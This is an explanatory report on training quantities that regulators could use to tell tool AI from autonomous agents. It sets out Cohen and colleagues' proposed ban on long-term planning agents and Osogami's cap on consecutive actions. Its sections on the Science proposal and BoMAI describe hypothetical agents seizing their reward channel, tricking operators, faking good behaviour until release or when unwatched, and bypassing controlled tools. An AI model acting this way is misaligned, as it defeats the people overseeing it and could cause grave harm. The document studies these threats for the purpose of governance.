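# Episode length, tool-call counts and reward horizon as reportable quantities in AI training

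## What an episode, a tool call and a reward horizon are, and why someone would declare them

Episode length, tool calls per episode, reward delay and credit-assignment horizon are four measurements of how a developer trains an AI model by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The four quantities measure how long one try lasts, how often the model uses outside software during it, how long the reward takes to arrive, and how much of the try the reward then affects. They matter to rule-makers because some proposals for governing AI would allow systems that work as tools but forbid training that produces autonomous agents able to pursue long plans. Such a rule needs a way to separate the two, and figures that developers can report are an obvious candidate.

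### How a language model learns from reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build large language models (LLMs) in stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then shows it sample requests with sample answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after both. In RL, the model's text receives a score, and training has to discover which text scores well because nobody supplies the right text.

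In one round of training, the developer's software gives the model a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem. The model writes until it produces a token that ends the text or reaches a length limit. The full text it writes is a rollout. A grader then turns the rollout into a number, the reward. The grader may be a separate model trained on people's comparisons of answers, a fixed rule (such as checking whether the answer matches the known one or whether the program passes its tests), or another language model acting as judge. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that the tokens in well-rewarded rollouts become more probable.

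GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs the same prompt several times and subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each rollout. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each token in a right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each token in a wrong answer gets a push of −0.25. The step that solved the problem gets the same push as the comma after it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of ways to assign credit more finely, calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter rollouts.

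Rollouts get longer once the model has tools. A tool call is a request by the model, such as a web search or a computer command, that outside software carries out and returns a result the model can read. The model then continues writing, and each uninterrupted stretch of its own output is a turn. According to Zhang, a single answer without tools runs from about 500 tokens for a school-level arithmetic problem to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Training for tool-using agents commonly involves 10 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and in one experiment on repairing software the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

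### Why a line between tools and agents needs a number

A tool does what its user directs, while an agent receives a goal and finds its own means. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and leaves every action on the way to the car, which must sometimes react before anyone could consult a human. This independence makes the taxi useful but also gives people less control over it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that "Tool AI" without that combination could deliver most of what people want while staying under their control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise named autonomous action as the central threat in an AFP interview after agents from OpenAI broke into the platform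 Hugging Face in July 2026 (published in The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). But no instrument measures autonomy, so a developer could deny in good faith that its next model will be a general autonomous agent, and an inspector would have no evidence to contradict it. Aguirre therefore wants "hard limits, and as unambiguous as possible".

Campaigners' descriptions of what they want to ban tend to fail that standard. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that a British MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and describes the target as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. That describes a finished system, so nobody can check it against a training run that has not yet started. Aguirre proposes limiting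 computation, because specialised chips are scarce and easy to count, though he concedes that better algorithms may in time make the amount irrelevant. Computation also measures only how much training there was. Two runs of equal size, one on arithmetic problems and one on forty-step computer tasks, look the same by that measure, but episode length, tool-call counts and reward horizon might distinguish them.

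Someone must also be able to check the figure, and one way is to put inspectors inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent evaluators with access like that of employees, who could examine training environments, agent logs and internal documents, among other things. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. The paper's recommended minimum programme covers the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment, so training horizons would be an addition. But an evaluator who can open a training environment can presumably also read its turn limit.

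*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI reviewer could screen an organisation's code and experiment logs and pass on only the findings that bear on compliance, so that trade secrets stay inside. Such a reviewer should be able to check a cap on episode length easily, since the cap is normally a line in a configuration file. It is harder to prove that the reviewer saw the code that actually ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) offers a stronger check, in which the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and repeats the training between them to see whether the result matches. This method is harder to apply to RL because the model produces its training data, the rollouts, as it trains. That rules out shuffling the data into a random order, one of the defences against a developer who constructs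 data to fake the result.

All of these checks depend on someone having already decided what to declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for recording what goes in and out of a data centre, explicitly leaves aside which workloads a rule should permit and whether the declared ones comply.

### The four quantities

An episode is the stretch of interaction, from a reset to an end, over which training adds up rewards to produce one training signal. If a model gives a single answer without tools, the episode is that answer. For an agent, it is typically the whole attempt at a task, including tool results. Its length can be measured in tokens or turns, and the choice of unit matters a good deal.

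In a board game, the rules determine when an episode ends. In language-model training, Yang and colleagues point out, the length depends on the model's own behaviour, because the text ends when the model emits a closing token. The developer controls a maximum length and the incentives. One method they describe gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed number of tokens and lowers that number from round to round; others deduct a little more for each overrun. A developer could therefore promise a maximum before a run but could report an average only afterwards, and the two may differ widely.

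A model can also learn from the rule that ends an episode. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, warns about two standard exercises, one that ends when a car reaches the top of a hill and another that ends when a pole falls over. An algorithm can solve either one by learning only whether the reward for each step is positive or negative, and then prolonging the episode if it is positive or finishing quickly if it is negative. A model may therefore learn different things from two runs with the same declared length if one stops at success and the other at a fixed count, so a declared length is more informative when the stopping rule is reported with it.

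People dispute how to count the tool calls in an episode, even though this sounds like the simplest of the four quantities, because one call can start a program that makes a hundred more.

Reward delay is the number of steps between an action and the reward used to judge it. Credit-assignment horizon is the number of steps back from a reward that the training update reaches. The two are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal in most language-model training, but delay depends on when the grader returns its score, while the horizon depends on how the algorithm uses that score. In both definitions a step may be a token, a turn or a tool call, so a number reported without its unit is of little use.

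### Discounting, and its absence

In general RL the usual way to shorten the horizon is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and rₜ is the reward t steps later. With γ = 0, every term but the first is zero, so only an action's immediate reward counts in training. Researchers call this myopic training. With γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes.

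For values in between, a rule of thumb defines the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is the return if every step gave a reward of 1 forever (1 + γ + γ² + …). This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Rewards lose value gradually with distance, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, while one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7%, so training gives almost no encouragement to an action whose only reward is that far off. If developers trained this way, a regulator could conveniently calculate the effective horizon from a single setting.

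In language model training, the credit-assignment horizon is mostly the same length as the episode. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all software for training language models sets γ = 1, and in many set-ups the only reward is one mark at the end of the episode. Every token then has the same return, the final mark, regardless of its position. The rule of thumb gives an infinite horizon at γ = 1, which only means that discounting sets no limit and the horizon stops where the episode ends. Yang and colleagues add that a γ below 1 would shrink the final reward for long answers and so favour short ones, but they find that researchers have hardly explored this.

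Even when a developer discounts rewards, an inspector can learn little from γ without knowing what counts as a step. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 60,000 tokens in 40 turns, the first turn still receives 68% of the final reward if the discount applies per turn. If it applies per token, the first token receives about 10⁻²⁶² of that reward.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, trains a second network to predict, from any point in a rollout, how much reward is still to come. It credits a token with the change in that prediction right after it, plus the later changes at a weight that shrinks by a factor γλ per step, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the horizon to declare would be the whole episode, even though a change 100 tokens later counts for only about 0.6% and the settings alone would give a horizon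 of around 20 tokens. The second network learned its predictions from the final reward, so a token that improves the odds of success raises the prediction immediately and gets its credit then. The final outcome therefore still affects the credit that the first token gets.

Developers also have a practical reason to stop giving a whole episode a single reward. Zhang notes that a single reward penalizes one wrong tool call at turn 3 as much as the dozens of correct calls after it. With 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, Zhang estimates that the useful signal per action, relative to the noise, is roughly a hundred times weaker than for a single answer. The survey counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that assign credit more finely, most of them for agents or for mixed settings. Some estimate the value of intermediate points by running the rest of the task several times, and others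 score each step as it happens. Many of them still aim at the final result and only divide the credit for it more precisely, so finer credit does not indicate a shorter horizon.

### Three training runs with invented numbers

In the first of three hypothetical runs, the model writes one 60,000-token answer without tools and receives one reward at the end. In the second, it makes 40 tool calls, writing 1,500 tokens for each, again 60,000 in total, and receives one reward after the last call. In the third, it makes the same 40 calls, but an overseer scores each one as soon as the model makes it, and the algorithm credits each call only with its own score (γ = 0 from call to call). The token counts exclude the text that the tools return. The last token before a reward has a delay of zero.

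| | Long answer, no tools | 40 calls, one final reward | 40 calls, one reward each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 60,000 tokens; 1 turn | 60,000 tokens; 40 turns | 60,000 tokens; 40 turns |
| Tool calls per episode | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Longest reward delay | 59,999 tokens; 0 turns | 59,999 tokens; 39 turns | 1,499 tokens; 0 turns |
| Credit-assignment horizon | 60,000 tokens; 1 turn | 60,000 tokens; 40 turns | 1,500 tokens; 1 turn |

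Episode length in tokens does not distinguish the three runs. The number of tool calls separates the long answer from the other two. The horizon in turns groups the long answer with the run that rewards each call, although the long answer involves 60,000 tokens of unbroken reasoning before its reward and the other run rewards only the next action.

Delay and horizon need separate lines on a form because the horizon can change while the delay stays the same. If the grader in the last run still scores every call immediately, but the algorithm now adds up all the scores that follow (γ = 1), the horizon is back at 40 turns. The algorithm credits the first call with the 39 later scores as well as its own, so a model can learn to make a poor-looking first call that sets up better ones.

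For any real training run, one can ask which of these numbers its developer would report and whether they would put the run over a proposed limit. Suppose, again with invented limits, that a rule forbade more than 10 tool calls per episode. It would allow the long answer but forbid both tool-using runs, including the one whose training never rewards a plan longer than one call. A limit of 10,000 tokens per episode would forbid all three. Limiting the credit-assignment horizon to 10 turns would forbid only the run with 40 calls and one final reward. People worried about agents probably have this run in mind, because its training favours whatever chain of 40 actions reaches the goal. Limiting the horizon to 10,000 tokens instead would also forbid the long answer. People disagree about whether it should, because a model that has learned to keep a plan going for 60,000 tokens without tools could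 be given tools the day after training.

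## The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page policy article published in *Science* on 5 April 2024, proposes that governments stop developers from building capable "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs). It was written by the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. They define an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", they write, and they also want stringent controls on the resources for building them.

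In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, recorded in September 2024, Cohen called RL agents with long horizons the central example of an LTPA in current research. He conceded that some systems fitting the definition would be harmless and a few even "magnificent". The ban would cover those too, because nobody yet knows how to build them reliably or to tell them from the dangerous ones. He would relax the ban once the science had advanced enough.

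### From maximising reward to losing control

In the *Science* article's example, a company trains an agent to run an online shop and uses profit as the reward. The reward reaches the agent through some physical channel, such as a number in a computer's memory or a key that a person presses. The agent can get a high reward by selling things well or by taking control of the channel. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the agent's experience cannot rule out the possibility that its task is to get the reward sent, whatever the state of the world. Each time people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the evidence fits this possibility as well as it fits the intended task.

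In the interview, Cohen listed the conditions for trouble. The agent has to form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people, and gather information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward could be worthwhile, and the downside of experimenting with this must not be extremely large. There also has to be a way for it to take over. Under these conditions, he argues, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize the infrastructure that people control, set its reward to the maximum, and then keep working to reduce the chance that anyone interrupts it. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent always has a use for more energy, and human extinction would be a likely side effect. In short, he argues that very advanced RL agents will be very good at maximising reward, and that fully maximising reward means eliminating threats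 to it.

The horizon matters because an agent that attempts a takeover gives up reward now for a chance of more later. A hypothetical agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its job. A takeover attempt would occupy it for 20 steps without reward, then earn it 1 per step if the attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed. Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, doing its job earns 500 and a successful takeover earns 980, so an attempt has the higher expected reward if its chance of success is above about 51%. Over 10 steps, an attempt earns nothing, because the horizon ends before the takeover is complete. But if a more capable agent needs only 2 steps, a successful takeover earns 8 over those 10 steps, compared with 5 for doing its job, and an attempt has the higher expected reward above a 62.5% chance of success. The safe horizon therefore depends on how quickly the agent could seize its reward, which is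 one reason to doubt that any fixed number of steps could define "long" as models improve.

The authors propose banning such agents without allowing developers to test them first, because they do not believe the tests would work. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen works, describes the difficulty of finding out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the opportunity. Cohen thinks that testing agents in a simulation they take for the real world would work until one of them saw through it, and that this agent would then have a strong reason to behave well until its release. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would not be evidence that this one was safe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a paper that draws on the *Science* article, adds simpler ways to defeat a test. An agent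 could behave harmlessly until a preset date by which its developer will have released it, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not watching.

In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the 2022 paper, Cohen asked whether laws could ensure that people never deploy such agents. The 2024 proposal applies earlier, when developers build them. The distrust of tests also explains this shift.

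### What "long" and "sufficiently capable" leave open

The definition refers to a horizon but doesn't give its length or unit. If an agent adjusts a shop's prices once a day, a 20-turn episode spans nearly three weeks. Generating a 60,000-token answer at 100 tokens per second takes ten minutes. If the shop agent writes 500 tokens a day, its episode has a sixth as many tokens as that answer but lasts about 2,900 times as long. A rule about long-term goals presumably concerns days, whereas training software counts tokens and turns.

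Two other words in the definition, *designed* and *expects*, refer to things that are hard to report. Whether someone designed an algorithm to plan depends on the developer's purpose, and what the algorithm expects depends on its internal workings. A training horizon is indirect evidence for both, since a developer who credits actions with rewards 200 turns later is plainly selecting for something that works over 200 turns. But a system might plan further ahead than its training ever rewarded.

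When his interviewer pressed him for a workable boundary, Cohen suggested a list of dangerous capabilities, with estimates of "the resources and training regime required to make such an agent". The only figures he gave were for compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. He first said that systems below 10 to the "20 something" might be safe to exempt, then that the level might be "10 to the 30 something", and called the approach crude. The two figures differ by a factor of around ten billion. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* also objects to measuring agents by training compute, arguing that much of their ability comes from computation while they are running, which training totals leave out.

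Cohen did not spell out the remaining item, "training regime". All four training quantities would fit naturally under it, and the credit-assignment horizon fits the definition best. He expects any boundary to catch some harmless systems, and is "not so optimistic" that researchers can draw a tight one before a law is needed.

### The pass for systems that imitate people

Cohen would exempt "pure human imitations" at any level of skill. He argues that a system trained only to predict what a person would write may need more than human ability to do it well, but the text it produces is no more effective than the person's own. He accepts that someone could retrain such a system to use that ability for another objective, in which case the exemption would presumably no longer apply.

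Very few products would qualify. In September 2024, when asked which side current chatbots fall on, Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid". He said they drew most of their strength from imitating human text but had also gone through RL, so he counted them as technically reinforcement learners, though weak ones. Developers now commonly train agents by RL over tens of turns, which moves the hybrids further from the exempt side.

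A hybrid that stays close to the imitator it started from is not necessarily safe. Developers try to keep it close with KL regularisation, a penalty that grows as the RL-trained model's probabilities move away from those of the original. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show mathematically that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the original is a predictive model of a trusted person. Such a model only estimates what the person would do, so staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to the person. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model this way and found signs that the result is relevant in practice, although they say today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. A developer therefore could not claim the ban's exemption merely by showing that its RL run started from an imitator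 and stayed near it.

### A room whose door opens after the episode ends

Five years before the *Science* article, Cohen had already described an agent whose horizon is limited by its surroundings. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) calls it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" is looser here than in the γ = 0 sense, because BoMAI counts all the rewards in its current episode and ignores only later ones.

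BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a set number of steps and a time limit. When the operator presses a button to leave, the software ends the episode and assigns zero reward to every remaining step before the door opens. The total reward is therefore final before anyone outside can learn what the agent wrote. The next episode starts only after an operator returns and the door locks again.

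The safety argument follows from this order of events. The agent chooses actions only to raise the current episode's reward. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the reward is fixed, so power over the outside world cannot raise it. In the invented arithmetic above, the room ensures that a takeover would take longer than the episode however clever the agent is, which no limit on the number of steps could do. The agent may still have reasons to influence the operator, for instance to stay in the room and keep giving rewards, but those reasons do not extend to the world outside the room.

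The agent also has to be useful. A human mentor takes over for whole episodes, less and less often as the agent learns, and the agent provably ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version, keeps the same design and argument. The algorithm in both versions is completely impractical because it has to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. In the 2024 interview, Cohen nonetheless said that people could build a boxed agent of this kind, though its isolation would be inconvenient for business.

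The authors found a gap in their own argument. The reward stays in a memory cell after the operator has gone, so a clever agent might consider tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, "my reward is what the operator enters" and "my reward is what the cell ends up holding" predict the same observations, so the agent cannot learn from experience which is right.

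Their solution is to weight the agent's initial beliefs against models of the world that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight to about a thousandth. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks it throughout, so the agent should settle on the frozen model. They prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on a harmless model approaches one as β approaches zero, assuming that harmful models do need more memory and that nobody tampers with the computer running the algorithm. Their evidence for the memory assumption is a survey of successful game-playing and control agents, which used more memory in larger environments. They offer the survey only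 as a proof of concept.

### What a declared episode length would have to certify

A developer might report episodes of at most 100 turns and cite BoMAI to show that its agent is safe. The turn limit alone would not support that claim. The reward for an episode must also be final when the episode ends, so that no later result can change the score and no later reward counts towards it. An inspector could probably check this condition from the grading and training code.

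It is much harder to certify that nothing the agent does can affect the outside world in a way that changes its reward before the episode ends. An agent with web access could fail this condition on its first tool call, because a request sent at turn 1 can alter a server that affects the episode at turn 5. Cutting the limit from 100 turns to 10 would not fix this. An agent in a properly sealed room could run for 10,000 steps without weakening the argument, which does not depend on episode length. A rule based on BoMAI would therefore have to address what the agent can reach during an episode, and episode length would matter mainly for showing when the episode ends.

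The agent's objective must also stop at the episode boundary. BoMAI's does by design, because its algorithm explicitly computes which actions maximise the current episode's reward. A language model trained by RL has no such written objective, and researchers dispute whether it could acquire goals that outlast its episodes. Even BoMAI needed the extra work on its beliefs, and its designers concluded that a well-arranged environment does not guarantee a well-behaved agent. Certification would also have to cover use after training, because a developer that trains a model in sealed episodes and then connects it to the internet for weeks has removed the boundary on which the argument depends.

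### Objections, and the proposal since 2024

Eleven days after the article appeared, the psychology blog Judgment Misguided disputed its first premise in *Existential risks from AI?* (2024). According to the post, reinforcement learning does not require a system to value reward. A reward simply makes the preceding response more likely, and a punishment makes it less likely. Engineers could build a system that sought rewards for their own sake, but it would do its task no better, and perhaps worse, because looking for other sources of reward would distract it. If they did build in self-interest, they could build in morality too.

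Cohen gives something close to a reply in his interview. He thinks that in a complicated world, an agent that considers many hypotheses about what brings reward, and acts on what it learns, will outperform one that does not. So the dispute is over whether, at high levels of skill, pursuing reward as such is an advantage that training would select for. The blog better describes how developers train language models today, since an algorithm such as GRPO does not require the model to predict its reward. Cohen's argument applies most directly to agents like BoMAI that explicitly calculate how to maximise reward, and it applies to language models only if enough training makes them behave as though they did the same. But the blog's point that reward-seeking would be a distraction is weak for an agent that can secure its reward completely, since that agent would score best by the measure used in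 training.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the core proposal and takes its warning seriously, but advises only "great caution" in building agents. Cohen complains that academics mostly avoid the argument, either by declining to speculate or by saying that another problem worries them more.

In 2026, Cohen restated the case with more emphasis on its drawbacks. In the abstract of *The loss of control of AI*, a March talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) names human imitation, myopia and pessimism as ways to remove the incentive to seize control. He says that all of them appear unavoidably to make a system less capable, so a company or country that adopted them would fall behind, and he concludes that avoiding a race to the bottom will need international coordination. In 2024 he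 had mentioned treaties as one option for dealing with other countries, alongside restricting their access to the necessary resources. The abstract still gives no figure for what counts as a long horizon.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a pessimistic agent that plans over a long discounted future, with no cut-off at the end of an episode. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a terrible reward of −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from an unfamiliar scheme. Whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. In a simplified case where L = 99 and the only possible outcomes are perfect rewards forever or the terrible reward forever, this happens once the agent gives the terrible outcome a 2% chance. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's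 own planning never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times.

Ebtekar and Cohen still warn that a strict reward maximiser could be catastrophically misaligned. But their own agent also compares plans by how well they serve a goal over a long horizon, so a sufficiently capable version would fall under the 2024 ban. Its discount factor would also look the same on a declaration form as that of the agent the ban is meant to stop.

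## The proposal to cap the number of consecutive actions

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo agrees with Cohen and colleagues that nobody should build capable long-term planning agents, but he wants a criterion that outsiders can observe. In his position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. The limit applies to deployed agents regardless of how developers built them, so a developer could train with episodes of any length as long as the finished agent stops within the limit.

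### Raising the limit one action at a time

Developers choose an agent's action space, the set of things it can do. Osogami argues that they can leave out anything catastrophic in itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so that each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances. A few harmless actions together probably carry little risk. But nobody can be confident that the same is true of thousands or millions of actions optimised by a capable planner.

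His rule therefore allows sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk, whatever the starting circumstances. For example, if agents have worked under a limit of 1,000 actions for some time without any sign of trouble, a regulator permits 1,001, and then 1,002 if nothing goes wrong for a further period. The count restarts when a human intervenes. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its task can consult a person and continue under close supervision.

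Osogami models the rule on compute thresholds, where people accept models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP because those trained with 10²⁴ have caused no disaster. That step is a factor of ten, whereas his example for agents adds a single action. If each step needed a week of observation, going from 100 to 1,000 actions would take about 17 years in single-action steps but one week in a tenfold step. Osogami leaves such choices to scientists and governments, though he intends the expansion to be slow. He argues that people usually make mistakes at a speed and scale that let others correct them, and that agents may not.

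### Why he counts actions and which ones

Research on safe RL usually judges an action together with the state of the environment. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on its contents. Some measures of an agent's impact take this approach, for example by checking whether the agent can still reach the states it could reach before. Osogami says these measures work mainly in simple simulated worlds. An agent on the open internet sees very little of its environment, and nobody knows which features of the world would give warning of an existential catastrophe. Actions are easier to handle, because the developer defines them in advance and can observe each one as it happens.

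The drawback is that a sequence has to be safe from any starting state. Osogami thinks this requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds, because in some mathematical models the starting point stops mattering after enough steps. He admits that the real world generally lacks this property and calls the action sequence a practical compromise.

He suggests counting only designated actions, such as physical actions and API calls (requests to another program or an online service), and leaving out tokens and internal reasoning. By his definition, an action must affect the environment, which reasoning alone does not do. A model could therefore reason for an hour, make one API call and use up one action.

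*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that already works under a limit of this kind. A person approves each campaign of measurements once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and a budget of injections into the instrument. The agent can then run the approved samples, analyse the results and repeat failed measurements, but it cannot exceed the budget. Searching the literature and analysing data do not count towards the budget. Injections are an unusually good unit because everyone can agree on what counts as one. Because the person also approves the candidate samples, safety does not depend on the budget alone.

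### Several agents, one graph

If one agent hands its results to another and both continue in parallel, counting their actions separately would understate what they do together. Osogami proposes treating their actions as a graph and applying the same rule to its size, so that graphs of N actions become acceptable once graphs of N−1 actions have been shown to pose very low risk. For example, if a coordinating agent takes 10 actions and then starts four helpers that take 30 each, every agent stays within a limit of 50, but the graph contains 130 actions.

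Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give an example of harm that is visible only when the agents' actions are considered together. A bank separates its advisory and trading agents so that confidential deal information cannot reach traders. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may breach the separation.

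A central controller can keep the joint count, and Osogami says that agents without one should report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Two companies' agents might edit the same public code, each building on the other's changes, without either company knowing that the agents' actions formed a single graph to count.

### What a developer would submit

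Under Osogami's proposal, a developer would define what counts as one action and submit the agent's action space, its autonomy limit, the method of counting, and evidence that the agent can operate safely up to that limit. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly suggest in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a third party issue certificates of how autonomously an agent may operate.

Developers would have considerable latitude in counting actions, since a call that starts a hundred others could count as one action or as a hundred. Two agents with a declared limit of 50 might then differ greatly in what they can do before anyone checks, and safety evidence about one would be of little use in assessing the other. A regulator could reduce the problem by fixing a common unit, such as each request that leaves the agent's computer, though this would count many trivial requests.

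Agents that write code are a further problem because they can act outside the action space in the developer's submission. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool its operators control. Existing law doesn't supply a unit either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not define "agent", and that its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both systems that request approval before every action and systems that never do.

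It is also unclear who would count the actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the amount of autonomy between human checks as a setting of the harness, the software around a model that runs its tool calls, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The company that trained the model may see very little of this. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API into sessions. It could analyse 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents but could not reconstruct the sequences they belonged to. It could follow work from start to finish only in Claude Code, its own coding product. Osogami lists how to make agents stop at the limit as a question for further research.

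### Does a safe T−1 support a safe T?

Osogami's argument for the extra action assumes that no single action taken from a "strongly acceptable" state leads to catastrophe, and that every approved sequence of T−1 actions ends in such a state. If both assumptions hold, the next action is safe. He says that empirical studies would have to verify them.

Suppose, however, that some disaster takes 49 harmless preparatory actions and a 50th that exploits them. Every sequence of 49 would end without harm, so the rule would permit 50. The assumption about where sequences end would be false, because the world would already be one action from disaster. Someone would have to inspect the state of the world to discover this, and Osogami counts actions because he thinks nobody can do that adequately. Kaptein and colleagues give an everyday two-step example. Reading a database is harmless, but reading it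 and then sending an external email may leak its contents.

An appendix to the paper puts the argument mathematically. Let g be an unknown risk score, with a sequence acceptable if g ≤ 0, and assume that g cannot rise by more than the distance between two sequences. If each extra action is a distance of 1, then

g(sequence of T−1 actions) ≤ −1 implies g(the same sequence plus one action) ≤ 0.

The evidence therefore has to show that the shorter sequences are safe with a margin of at least 1. Observing that they cause no harm is not enough, because a sequence with a score of −0.1 would cause no harm either. Osogami notes that rescaling the distance lets the assumption accommodate a faster rise in risk. But then one extra action covers a larger distance and needs a larger margin, and nobody knows how large.

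A fixed number of recorded runs covers a smaller share of the possible action sequences as T grows. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10¹³ possible sequences of length 10, ignoring the details of each action. A billion recorded runs would cover at most one in 10,000 of them, and there are 20 times as many sequences of length 11. Kaptein and colleagues call the set of possible behaviours potentially unbounded for agents that can run code.

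A regulator would therefore have to rely on a sample. After a million independent runs without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is still about three per million, or 3,000 catastrophes in a billion runs. Osogami warns in another appendix that guarantees about averages may be unsuitable for events of extremely low probability and extremely high impact. He is discussing comparisons of agents by their typical outputs, but the warning applies equally to the record of past runs. That record also covers only particular agents, and a more capable agent, or one that behaves well until its limit rises, could choose a sequence that none of them tried.

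Safety at T−1 consecutive actions supports safety at T only if risk rises gradually with length, and the rule includes no way to check this. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and he calls a length limit "neither a novel idea nor a sufficient solution", offering it as a baseline for further research. Even if this inference fails, the limit could still be useful because it gives people a regular chance to notice a problem.

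The value of a cap depends on what counts as an intervention. If clicking "continue" resets the count, an agent with a limit of 100 needs only 19 clicks to take 2,000 actions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face many requests under time pressure may approve them without scrutiny. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupt it more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users). Anthropic, which sells such agents, concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Osogami's rule would require approval of every action only at T = 1.

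### Alternatives to counting

No direct reply to Osogami's paper appears to have come out by October 2026, but other researchers have proposed different ways to limit agents. Kaptein and colleagues would check each proposed action against everything the agent has done and estimate the probability that it breaks a policy. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise argues that checks on single actions are not enough when the risk depends on what came before. In this scheme, a length limit is a policy based only on the number of actions taken. More detailed policies could block an email sent after a database read while allowing a thousand harmless searches. But someone has to write each policy in advance, and Osogami assumes that nobody can list the routes to an existential catastrophe. Kaptein and colleagues also present no experiments.

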